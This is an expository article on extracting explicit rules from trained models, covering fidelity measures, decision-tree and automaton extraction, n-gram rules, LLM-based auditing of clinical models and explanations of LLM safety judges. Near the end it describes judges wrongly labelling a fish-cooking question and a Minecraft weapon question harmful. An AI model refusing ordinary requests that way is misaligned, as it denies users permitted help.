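# Extracting the general rules that trained models follow when context changes the answer

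## What it means for a trained model to follow a general rule

Rule extraction is the recovery of explicit statements that predict what a trained machine-learning model will do. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody writes down the policy it follows. A training procedure runs the model on examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough training, the model also handles new inputs, and its outputs show regularities. For example, a spam filter blocks most messages of a certain kind, and a chatbot declines most requests of a certain kind. A *rule* specifies what the model will do for every input in a stated range, such as "It blocks any message that has a link and no greeting." The description "It is wary of links" is too vague to be a rule because nobody could use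 it to predict a particular output.

### Describing the outputs and producing them

A small network from the 1980s shows how a regularity can arise without anyone building it in. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network on pairs of sound patterns, one for a verb's root and one for its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the weights started at zero. Training slightly lowered the weights from active inputs to any output unit that was wrongly on, and raised them if the unit was wrongly off. No part of the network stood for "add -ed", but the network came to behave in accordance with that rule. It also reproduced the general course of children's learning, including a stage at which they say "camed". Rumelhart and McClelland compare this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing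 on each other. The shape can be described by a rule that is not stated anywhere in the wax.

Good evidence that a rule describes a model's outputs may not be evidence that the model uses that rule to produce them. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, by studying how it turns adjectives into nouns such as "availability" and "selfishness". They fitted two kinds of program to the same training text, one that learns rules and one that works by similarity to remembered words. They then gave the programs and GPT-J 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings. For the regular endings -able and -ish, both kinds of program matched GPT-J equally often (89.3% and 99.7% of the time, respectively), so these endings could not distinguish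 them. For the variable endings -ive and -ous, the best similarity program matched GPT-J on 68.8% and 70.3% of the words, and the best rule learner on 66.2% and 65.7%. Those margins are narrow, and the one for -ive is not statistically significant. Individual words give clearer evidence. For the invented "pepulative", the rule learner chose -ity, while GPT-J preferred -ness, as did the similarity program that takes account of how often "manipulativeness" occurs in the training text.

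It also matters which inputs a rule is said to cover. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to sort strings of brackets into two classes. Each training string satisfied either both or neither of two rules: having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and nesting them properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind, called *in-distribution* inputs, so both rules describe every model about equally well on them. On *out-of-distribution* strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, some models went by the count and others by the nesting.

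### Fidelity and accuracy

Write f for the model and g for the rule. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which they give the same output:

F(g) = P[g(x) = f(x)]

Here P is the probability over inputs x drawn from the stated range. *Accuracy* is the probability that an output matches the correct label y(x). The rule g has accuracy A(g) = P[g(x) = y(x)], and the model f has accuracy A(f) = P[f(x) = y(x)].

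In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured both how often decision trees agreed with trained networks and how often the trees were correct. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a network and builds a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the input) from the answers. The tree is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a more complex one. They scored the trees on *held-out inputs*, which they had not used for fitting. On records of heart patients, the networks were right 84.5% of the time and the trees 81.8%, and they agreed with each other on 94.1% of patients. There were only two possible diagnoses, so either the tree or the network was right whenever they disagreed. The network was therefore right and the tree wrong for about 4.3% of patients, and the reverse was true for about 1.6%.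 On a set of DNA sequences, the trees matched the correct labels (87.6%) more often than they matched the networks (85.7%).

A faithful rule has to copy the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of inputs. A rule with perfect fidelity is wrong on exactly the other 10%, while a rule that corrects half of those mistakes and otherwise copies the model has 95% accuracy but only 95% fidelity. The rule's accuracy and the model's can differ by at most 1 − F(g), since one can be right where the other is wrong only if their outputs differ. *NN2Rules (2022)* breaks a network down completely into a list of rules, so the full list has 100% fidelity and exactly the network's accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, concluded that researchers had been mixing two goals. They should ignore fidelity if they want a readable classifier, and ignore accuracy if they want to know how the network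 behaves. In the second case, they should even be suspicious of a rule that is more accurate than the network.

A rule can have high fidelity and still explain very little about a model. If a moderation model lets 97 of every 100 messages through, the rule "it lets everything through" has a fidelity of 97% but doesn't identify which messages the model blocks. A rule's fidelity, F, should therefore be compared with B, the fidelity of always guessing the most common output. One way to express the gain is (F − B) / (1 − B), the share of the gap between B and perfect fidelity that the rule closes. For this model, a rule with 98% fidelity closes a third of the gap. *DeforestVis (2023)*, which presents a tool that uses plain agreement as its measure, acknowledges that such measures may fall short on imbalanced data.

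The choice of inputs can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. *AtomEx* (2026) fits small scorecards that each imitate an image classifier's decision about whether a picture belongs to one class. The scorecards agree with the classifier about 99% of the time, but mostly on pictures unrelated to the class. Agreement fell to between 51% and 80% on rejected pictures nearer the classifier's cut-off, though that range comes from groups of only 13 and 5 images. Among closely related classes, the scorecards accepted many pictures that the classifier rejected. Average agreement is therefore a seriously limited measure, because people usually consult a rule about borderline cases.

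When a model outputs a number, exact agreement is too strict a test of a surrogate, so researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models (2026)* reports values of .81 to .95 for surrogates of an automated essay marker. The best surrogate in every condition was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is too complex for a person to hold in mind as a rule. Summaries based on theories of writing were easier to read but less faithful.

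*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization (2026)* expresses this trade-off in the usual method for building a surrogate, which minimises disagreement with the original model plus a penalty on complexity. The survey also distinguishes agreement on a finite sample from exact agreement on every possible input, which is much harder but which some methods for combinations of decision trees achieve. Even exact agreement covers only outputs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls it external fidelity and warns that it does not guarantee the surrogate decides the way the original does.

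### When context changes the answer

Short rules are easy to find when each part of an input affects the output the same way every time, which seldom happens in language. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) illustrates this with the word "green". A simple rule works for a green cube, which is both green and a cube, but not for green tea (more yellow than green), a green light (permission to go ahead) or a green card (a path to US citizenship).

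To define this exactly, let a be one part of an input and c the rest, and let f be a numerical output such as a score or a probability. The effect of adding a is

Δ(a, c) = f(c with a) − f(c without a)

The model is *context-sensitive* with respect to a if Δ(a, c) differs between at least two settings of c. In practice, experimenters estimate the effect by masking. For example, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions (2026)* replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a neutral placeholder and compares the model's outputs. A sentence with a placeholder is a slightly odd input, so the estimate depends somewhat on the masking method.

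A hypothetical assistant gives each request a danger score. Each request mentions either a "process" (a running computer program, which programmers "kill" when they stop it) or a "neighbour", and the verb "kill" is either present or masked. The score is 1 when "kill" is present and the request mentions a neighbour, and 0 otherwise.

| Request | Model's score | Best sum of word weights | "kill" AND "neighbour" |
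|---|---|---|---|
| process, no verb | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| kill, process | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| neighbour, no verb | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| kill, neighbour | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Adding "kill" leaves the score unchanged in one context and raises it by 1 in the other. A sum of separate word weights gives "kill" a single weight, so its effect must be the same in both contexts. Fitting the first three rows exactly would require every weight to be zero, which would make the sum 0 in the last row too. The least-squares fit in the third column is wrong in all four rows. A conjunction, which holds only when both words are present, is right in all four.

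The sum would still be enough if the assistant only announced "refuse" or "answer", because a cut-off at 0.5 separates the last row from the rest. Its failure shows only in the raw scores. With XOR, the rule that exactly one of two conditions holds, no cut-off works for a sum of weights. The two inputs with a single condition must score above the cut-off, while the input with neither condition and the input with both must score at or below it. This is impossible because the scores of the first two inputs add up to the same total as the scores of the other two.

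If k yes-or-no facts about the context can matter, there are 2^k combinations, and the model could in principle treat each one differently. Ten such facts give 1,024 combinations and twenty give 1,048,576. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, name this growth as the main difficulty for methods that search through combinations of inputs to a network's units. Scoring each word separately avoids this problem but misses interactions between words (*SPEX*, 2025).

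Whether a short rule is possible depends on how many of the combinations a model uses. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference (2026)* reports that a compact set of strong interactions, such as "all of these words" and "any of these words", dominates the predictions of language models. If no interaction involves more than three out of twenty variables, a complete description needs at most 1,351 terms instead of about a million. *ProxySPEX (2025)* reports that larger interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same words, which makes them easier to find. However, both results are about masked versions of a single input. A few interactions may account for a model's answer to one prompt, and a different few for its answer to the next, so a short description of each answer does not guarantee a short rule for all of them.

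### Inside the model

Some methods use the model's internal workings as well as its outputs, and describing them requires a few more terms. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all are *transformers*, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately, and attention layers combine information from several positions.

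An *attention head* is one component of an attention layer. For the current token, it scores that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of information from those tokens. Each score depends on both the current token and the token being scored. A head can therefore give a large weight to an earlier "kill" when the current token is "neighbour" while giving it almost no weight when the current token is "process", which is one way context affects the computation.

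A *feature* is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents some property of the input, such as a mention of a Canadian city. Researchers look for directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Their usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that approximates the activity at a position as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activity closely while using few features at once, but some of the activity always remains unexplained. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns of tokens to describe when such features switch on.

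A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour when the rest is disabled. *Circuit faithfulness* is how much of the full model's performance on the behaviour the circuit retains by itself. Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not show which mechanism the model uses, because many different circuits can be perfectly faithful. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, and then tried every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Large language models may be different, but Méloux and colleagues argue that this would have to be shown.

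*Ablation* means disabling a component, or replacing its activity, to see what changes in the output. It tests whether the component contributes to a behaviour or merely accompanies it. In the bracket-sorting models, Li and colleagues found attention heads whose patterns predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule. Ablation showed that some of these heads worked against that rule.

### Rule extraction since the 1980s

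Zhou traces attempts to extract rules from neural networks to Stephen Gallant, who in 1988 published a routine for drawing if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system could explain its inferences. Many more methods followed in the 1990s, along with a workshop at the 1996 NIPS conference and a classification that is still in use. It distinguishes methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs, methods that extract rules unit by unit and then join them, and methods that combine the two approaches. Meanwhile, other researchers converted networks that read sequences into finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Interest then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did, and returned with the recent concern about interpretability. El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted 81 distinct methods for feedforward networks, all but three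 of which aim to explain the whole network rather than a single decision. Most of them suit shallow networks. Transformers are harder, and one reason, according to Friedman and colleagues, is that attention allows a richer class of patterns than automata and other traditional formalisms can capture.

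## Fitting rules to a model's inputs and outputs

People outside the company that built a model can often only send it inputs and record the outputs. To extract a rule, they choose the inputs, choose the form of the rule, query the model, fit the rule to the outputs, and measure the rule's fidelity on held-out inputs.

Real records contain realistic combinations of values, but they are limited in number and may include few rare cases. A program can generate any number of inputs, but some will describe things that never occur, and part of the rule will then be about those. Inputs generated close to one particular case give a simpler rule that holds only near that case. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, call such a rule a local surrogate, as opposed to a global one that covers the whole model. An investigator can also search for inputs on which the current rule and the model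 disagree. These are the most informative inputs for improving the rule, but estimating fidelity requires a separate sample, because one picked for disagreement is biased.

The form of the rule determines which patterns it can express briefly. A weighted sum can combine many small effects, but it cannot make one feature's effect depend on the others. A decision tree can, because each test applies only to inputs that took a certain path through the earlier tests. However, the tree may need a separate branch for every combination. The extreme case is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a tree that tests one digit at a time has to test every digit on every path. For strings of ten digits, the tree contains 1,023 tests in total. A finite automaton needs only two states for strings of any length. For images and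 long texts, the investigator may first have to describe each input using concepts that a rule can use.

Queries take time and often money. A numerical score is more informative than a label alone because it reveals small effects. Measuring fidelity takes more queries. If a rule agrees with the model on 950 of 1,000 held-out inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. Even if the two agree on all of 2,000 inputs, the 95% upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 0.15%, and that limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way.

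### Growing a decision tree from queries

TREPAN, the algorithm with which Craven and Shavlik built decision trees from networks in the 1990s, shows what generated inputs are good for. An ordinary tree-building program divides its training data at every test and soon runs short. One of their data sets has 303 heart patients, so four even splits would leave about 19 patients in each branch, which is a poor basis for choosing a fifth test. TREPAN can invent more patients and get the network's diagnosis for each. It works as follows:

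1. Label every training example with the network's output instead of the correct answer, and put all the examples in one node.
2. Pick the node where further splitting could remove the most disagreement. The score is the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by one minus the tree's fidelity there. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03 and comes before one that 40% reach with 95% fidelity, which scores 0.02.
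3. Generate new examples until the node has at least 1,000. TREPAN draws each value at random according to how common it is in the training data, and makes sure that the example satisfies all the tests on the path to the node.
4. Find the single test that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The result may take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which replaces three separate conjunctions.
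5. Stop splitting a branch once sampling shows, with high confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same output. Stop altogether at 15 tests.

The finished trees had between 9 and 12 tests on average, depending on the data set. For US congressional voting records, they agreed with the networks on 95.9% of held-out cases. For recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data, used 155 tests and was right 90.3% of the time. TREPAN used 10 tests and was right 91.4% of the time, though some of its tests combined several conditions. On all four data sets, trees copied from a network were more accurate than trees learned from the original labels.

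Step 3 is the weak point because TREPAN draws each value separately and, apart from applying the tests on the path, ignores how values are related. If older patients in the data tend to have higher blood pressure, the invented patients will not show this, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests on people unlike any real patient. This may have lowered the reported fidelity, but it didn't inflate it, because Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real held-out records.

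The limit of 15 tests is also a choice. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity. In those cases, the limit keeps the tree readable but lowers its fidelity.

### Learning an automaton

A tree tests a fixed list of properties, so it suits patient records better than strings of varying length. A finite automaton is a natural form of rule for strings. It reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked "accept".

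Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns an automaton through two kinds of query. With a *membership query*, the algorithm checks whether the model accepts a particular string. With an *equivalence query*, it checks whether a candidate automaton matches the model on every string. If not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, describes how the algorithm keeps track of states. The algorithm maintains a list of access strings, each representing one state, and a list of test endings. It treats two strings as leading to the same state if the model gives matching outputs for them with every test ending on the list. Both lists start with only the empty string. The algorithm then extends each access string by each symbol of the alphabet. If an extension behaves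 like an existing access string, the algorithm records a transition to that string's state. Otherwise, it adds the extension as a new access string. Once every extension matches an access string, the lists define an automaton, and the algorithm makes an equivalence query.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. Five membership queries are enough to build a candidate:

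| String | Network's output | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | makes this the starting state, A |
| 0 | reject | adds a transition: 0 leads from A back to A |
| 1 | accept | creates a new state, B |
| 10 | accept | adds a transition: 0 leads from B back to B |
| 11 | reject | adds a transition: 1 leads from B to A |

The candidate switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts if it ends in state B. It is correct, so the equivalence query produces no counterexample and the algorithm stops.

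Parity is easy because the two states give different outputs straight away. Worrell works through a harder case, in which the model accepts strings of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The model rejects the empty string, "a" and "b", so the first candidate has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample "bbb" refutes it. The algorithm finds the point in "bbb" where the candidate goes wrong, and adds one access string and one test ending. The second candidate has two states but still rejects everything, so "bbb" refutes it too. The third has the four states required, because the counterexamples have separated states that looked the same at first.

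Equivalence queries are also the hard part in practice, because a trained network cannot answer them. No finite set of membership queries can identify the right automaton alone, since infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes the usual substitute for an equivalence query when the model is a black box, which is to test the candidate automaton systematically on many strings. A candidate that passes every test may still be wrong on an untested string.

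Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better way to search for counterexamples, but it requires access to the model's internals. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Their program divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as a state of a second automaton that approximates the network. It then compares this automaton with the L* candidate. When the two disagree on a string, the program runs the network on that string to see which is wrong. If the candidate is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits a region and starts the comparison again. The two automata can agree and both be wrong about the network, so the method doesn't prove that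 the candidate is equivalent to the network.

For each of seven small benchmark languages, the program recovered the right automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also compared its search through hidden states with random testing, using two networks they had trained to accept strings of letters and brackets if the brackets were balanced. No finite automaton can do this for every depth of nesting, because it would need a new state for each level. Each counterexample raised the depth that the candidate automaton could handle by about one. Within 400 seconds, the search had reached depth 8 for both networks, while random testing had reached depth 2 for one and 3 for the other. The deeper automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, and the shallower ones on 87% and 94%. Random strings over 28 symbols almost never contain deeply nested balanced brackets,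 so random testing rarely finds useful counterexamples.

The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The program could not extract a usable rule for this network. After about three minutes, its candidate automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

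### Large alphabets and transformers

L* extends every access string by every symbol, so its cost grows with the alphabet. In Worrell's version, an automaton with m states over k symbols takes at most m equivalence queries and

(m + mk)m + m log n

membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. For ten states and two symbols, the first term is 300. For ten states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is about five million. The search for counterexamples also becomes harder, since there are more possible strings of every length.

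In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) avoid the first problem by labelling each transition with a range of inputs instead of a single symbol. A lattice automaton might move from one state to another on any number between −10 and 0, so a few transitions can cover infinitely many inputs. Their program records what a network does on a sample of sequences, including its hidden states, builds a branching diagram of these records, and merges states whose hidden states point in similar directions. It does not use L*. They tested it on number versions of the same seven benchmark languages, one of which forbids three negative numbers in a row. The automata had between one and four states and agreed with the networks on every test sequence.

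This removes the need for a finite alphabet, but the user has to decide beforehand how to divide up the inputs. In the benchmark the right division is obvious, because the languages depend only on whether numbers are above or below zero. If the division is too coarse, the program cannot represent the network faithfully, and the user has to try a finer one. Finding the right groups of inputs often takes most of the effort of finding a rule, and this method leaves that to the user. The method also needs hidden states, so someone who can only send queries cannot use it. Slimi and colleagues leave tests on real-world tasks to future work.

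Transformers pose another difficulty because they have no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next, since attention can draw on every earlier symbol directly. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, add that a transformer represents the same symbol differently depending on its position in the string, whereas an automaton treats it the same way everywhere. They first fit a stand-in model that has states, then extract an automaton from it. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the automaton's states then correspond to the stand-in's states and not to anything in the transformer. They instead use the transformer's activity just before its output layer as the state.

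Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols from seven simple languages and tested them on strings of 100. They recovered exactly the intended automaton in all three runs for five of the languages, and in two of three runs for a sixth. For the seventh, parity, the transformers were right 45.8% of the time at the end of the long strings, and the extracted automata matched them 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. A two-state rule describes parity perfectly, but these transformers followed it only on strings shorter than those in training.

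In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network on the same rule, parity, using only strings of up to ten digits. It still gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000. They extracted automata from its hidden states throughout training. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a large tree that fitted the training strings. Finally, its states merged until only a finite number remained, and the network began to handle strings of any length. Whether a short rule exists for a model therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

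### N-gram rules for language models

No small automaton is likely to describe a language model's next word. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried simpler rules, and many of them. Each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens and does one of three things with each: keep it, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. The rule then looks up the resulting pattern in the model's training text and predicts the next token t from the counts:

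R(t) = (times the pattern occurs followed by t) / (times it occurs followed by any token)

For a text that ends in "the tired dog", one rule uses what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Another drops "tired" and uses what followed "the dog". A third allows any single token in place of "tired". These rules require the training text as well as the model's outputs, so they can't be fitted to most commercial models.

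Nguyen tested the rules on transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on Wikipedia. The rule chosen for a context gave the same most likely next token as the transformer in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

For each context, the procedure computes the transformer's prediction, compares it with every rule's prediction, and selects the closest rule. These figures are therefore not fidelity in the usual sense. A rule with 79% fidelity would let someone predict the transformer's top token 79% of the time without running the transformer, but this procedure needs the transformer's prediction before it can pick a rule. Nguyen says this explicitly and calls the results descriptions, not explanations.

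The paper's baseline shows how much the choice matters. It is a single fixed rule that uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that appears in the training text.

| Rules available | How the rule is chosen | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one to seven tokens, all kept | longest run found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Last one to seven tokens, all kept | closest to the transformer's prediction | 65.2% | 52.7% |
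| The same, plus dropped tokens and wildcards | closest to the transformer's prediction | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first row measures ordinary fidelity. The second uses the same kind of rule, so its gain of nearly nine percentage points comes entirely from consulting the transformer's answer. The remaining gain of 14 or 15 points comes from having more rules to choose from, which makes it hard to interpret. Some of the extra rules may capture something real about how the transformer uses context, but a larger set also gives more chances of a match.

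Nguyen points out that, in the extreme case, a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would always contain a match for the top prediction. To guard against this, Nguyen also compares whole probability distributions, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. On TinyStories the average distance falls from 0.466 for the fixed rule to 0.274 for the full set, so the extra rules bring the predictions closer to the transformer's. On average, the chosen rule and the transformer still disagree about where to put more than a quarter of the probability.

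Turning this collection into one general rule would require predicting from the context alone which pattern applies. Nguyen leaves that to future work, but compares five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders. In contexts where the five agree closely, some n-gram rule usually comes close to their predictions, even if the context is rare in the training text. Their agreement is not enough to identify the rule, so the part that depends on context remains unexplained.

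### Auditing clinical models through queries alone

In all these methods, a person decides in advance what form the rule will take and how to choose the inputs. A language model can instead make both decisions as it goes along. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this works on models with known faults.

The researchers used records of 19,435 stroke patients from a large international trial. Each record has 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. They trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. That gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in total. One copy predicted too low a risk for a particular subgroup, one reversed the effect of a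 known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The flaws were large. The first, for example, would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could only run code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the model's predictions. It audited each model three times without being told whether a flaw was present. Each audit had to produce a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging these before any audit began.

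The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Since the three audits of each model always gave the same verdict, this amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws. A script written for the purpose found all 24, but its programmers knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. It is not known how well it would find a kind that its instructions didn't name.

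It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, typically minor steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions move in steps by design. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that the checks could not find in the model. Clean models received 17 reports on average, and flawed models received 10. Audits that found the planted flaw nearly always listed it first, but clean models also received lists, so a user could not tell from an item's position whether the model was flawed. This is easy to remedy, because a program can check each reported problem with further queries before anyone reads it.

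A true statement about a model can also be false about patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. Much of what a faithful description of a flexible model captures is noise that the model learned from its training data.

### When a rule is too long to read

On patients that the models had not seen in training, the surrogates closely reproduced the models' outputs, with an average R² of 0.976. Liu and Yang also fitted a simpler formula with 42 terms, as an analyst might, and it reached 0.959. The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, and the additional 86 reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. For a patient with a risk near 50%, the typical error in the predicted risk fell from about 4.6 percentage points to 3.1. Neural networks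 were the hardest to describe, with errors of nearly 7 points.

Whether a formula with 128 terms still explains a model depends partly on what the terms are. In a typical surrogate, about 25 were products of two inputs, which is how such a formula represents context sensitivity. The other hundred or so each involved a single input. At most 25 of these can be straight-line effects, one for each input, so the rest must mainly be bends in a line. Only the four inputs that take more than two values can have bends, so most of the terms probably describe the shapes of four curves, which a reader could understand from four graphs.

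The products are harder to understand. With 25 of them across 25 inputs, each input interacts with two others on average, so a graph of one input alone can't show its effect for every patient. A doctor could still work through the formula for one patient, but could not keep the whole pattern in mind or predict the model's output without a calculator. Liu and Yang similarly regard such a surrogate as a description that people can test rather than one a clinician can read at a glance, and they expect a shorter one to be less faithful.

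When a rule is too long to read, a program can still use it to answer specific questions. State and colleagues built REASONX to do this. It converts a decision tree into linear constraints, so a user can ask about cases where some inputs are unknown. In their example, a tree uses the temperature of the room and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. Given only that the room is at −10 degrees, REASONX works out that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. Similarly, a doctor could ask which blood pressures would put a drowsy 80-year-old in the high-risk group, and get a rule with one condition from a tree with hundreds of branches. When the tree is a surrogate for another model, the answer is true of that model only where the two agree, so State and colleagues require the surrogate to have high fidelity.

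## Recovering the criteria used by classifiers and automated judges

Before fitting a rule to a spam filter or a content moderator, an investigator has to decide which features of the text the rule's conditions will refer to. Text doesn't come with ready-made variables like the age and blood pressure in a medical record. Words are the easiest choice because a program can check for them exactly.

In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) extracted rules from a text model's outputs with a method called GELPE. GELPE first uses a local explainer to score how much each word contributed to a single output. LIME, one of the seven explainers they tried, deletes random words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weight for each word. GELPE combines the scores from many texts and keeps the K most important words.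 It then records which of these words and which sequences of them appear in each text, and uses this record to fit a decision tree that predicts the model's outputs. Each branch of the tree becomes one rule in an ordered list, and a rule applies only if no earlier one did.

For a model that separates spam from genuine YouTube comments, a list of 32 rules built from 50 words had 88% fidelity. One sign of spam was the misspelling "suscribe". With 150 words, fidelity rose to 94%, but the list grew to 57 rules averaging more than nine conditions each. A model that sorted tweets about the 2016 US election by moral theme was much harder to capture in rules. Several of those lists had over 400 rules with about 20 conditions each. The choice of local explainer also mattered, since the seven explainers often disagreed about which words were important to the same model.

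Word rules become long partly because people can express one idea in many ways. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" A rule that blocks messages containing both "cut off" and "heads" needs an exception for "fish", then others for "prawns", "chicken" and "broccoli". A single exception for cooking would cover them all, but a program can't search a text for a concept like cooking the way it searches for a word. A method for writing such rules needs a source of concepts and a way to tell when each one is present.

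### Explaining one verdict with "because" and "despite"

Companies increasingly use language models to grade or screen text from people or other models, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms for explaining such judges. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges those explanations into general rules.

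The fish question is their example of a prompt that a judge wrongly labels harmful. CLoVE explains the verdict in four steps:

1. A separate language model, the generator, argues for each possible verdict and condenses its arguments into short concepts. For "harmful" these include "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", and for "harmless" they include "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The generator is a separate model because many judges can output only a label.
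2. LIME finds the words in the prompt that pushed the judge towards each verdict. "Cut off" counted towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
3. A language model acting as verifier checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops any concept without support. This is meant to catch concepts that the generator has made up.
4. CLoVE puts the remaining concepts together: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

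The "despite" clause is useful to whoever wrote the judge's instructions. In another example, a judge labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it asks how to make a weapon, despite the video game context. The clause suggests amending the instructions to exclude fictional settings.

The check in step 3 is rather loose. It passed "Genuine inquiry", although "fish" and "cooking" are little evidence that a question is genuine. The procedure also doesn't test the claim by Gajcin and colleagues that the verified concepts are causally sufficient to flip the verdict. LIME tests the effect of deleting words, and the verifier compares the concepts with those words, but no step removes the culinary context as a whole and queries the judge again. The concepts are therefore plausible reasons for the verdict, proposed by a model other than the judge. Asking the judge for its reasons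 may not be much better. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reports that the reasons given by human and model annotators often don't reflect how they decided, and it infers their criteria from their labels alone.

### Merging explanations into general rules

GloVE puts the concepts from all the explanations into one graph, with a group of nodes for each verdict. It draws an arrow from every "because" concept to every "despite" concept in the same explanation. The fish prompt adds two concepts to each group and four arrows between them.

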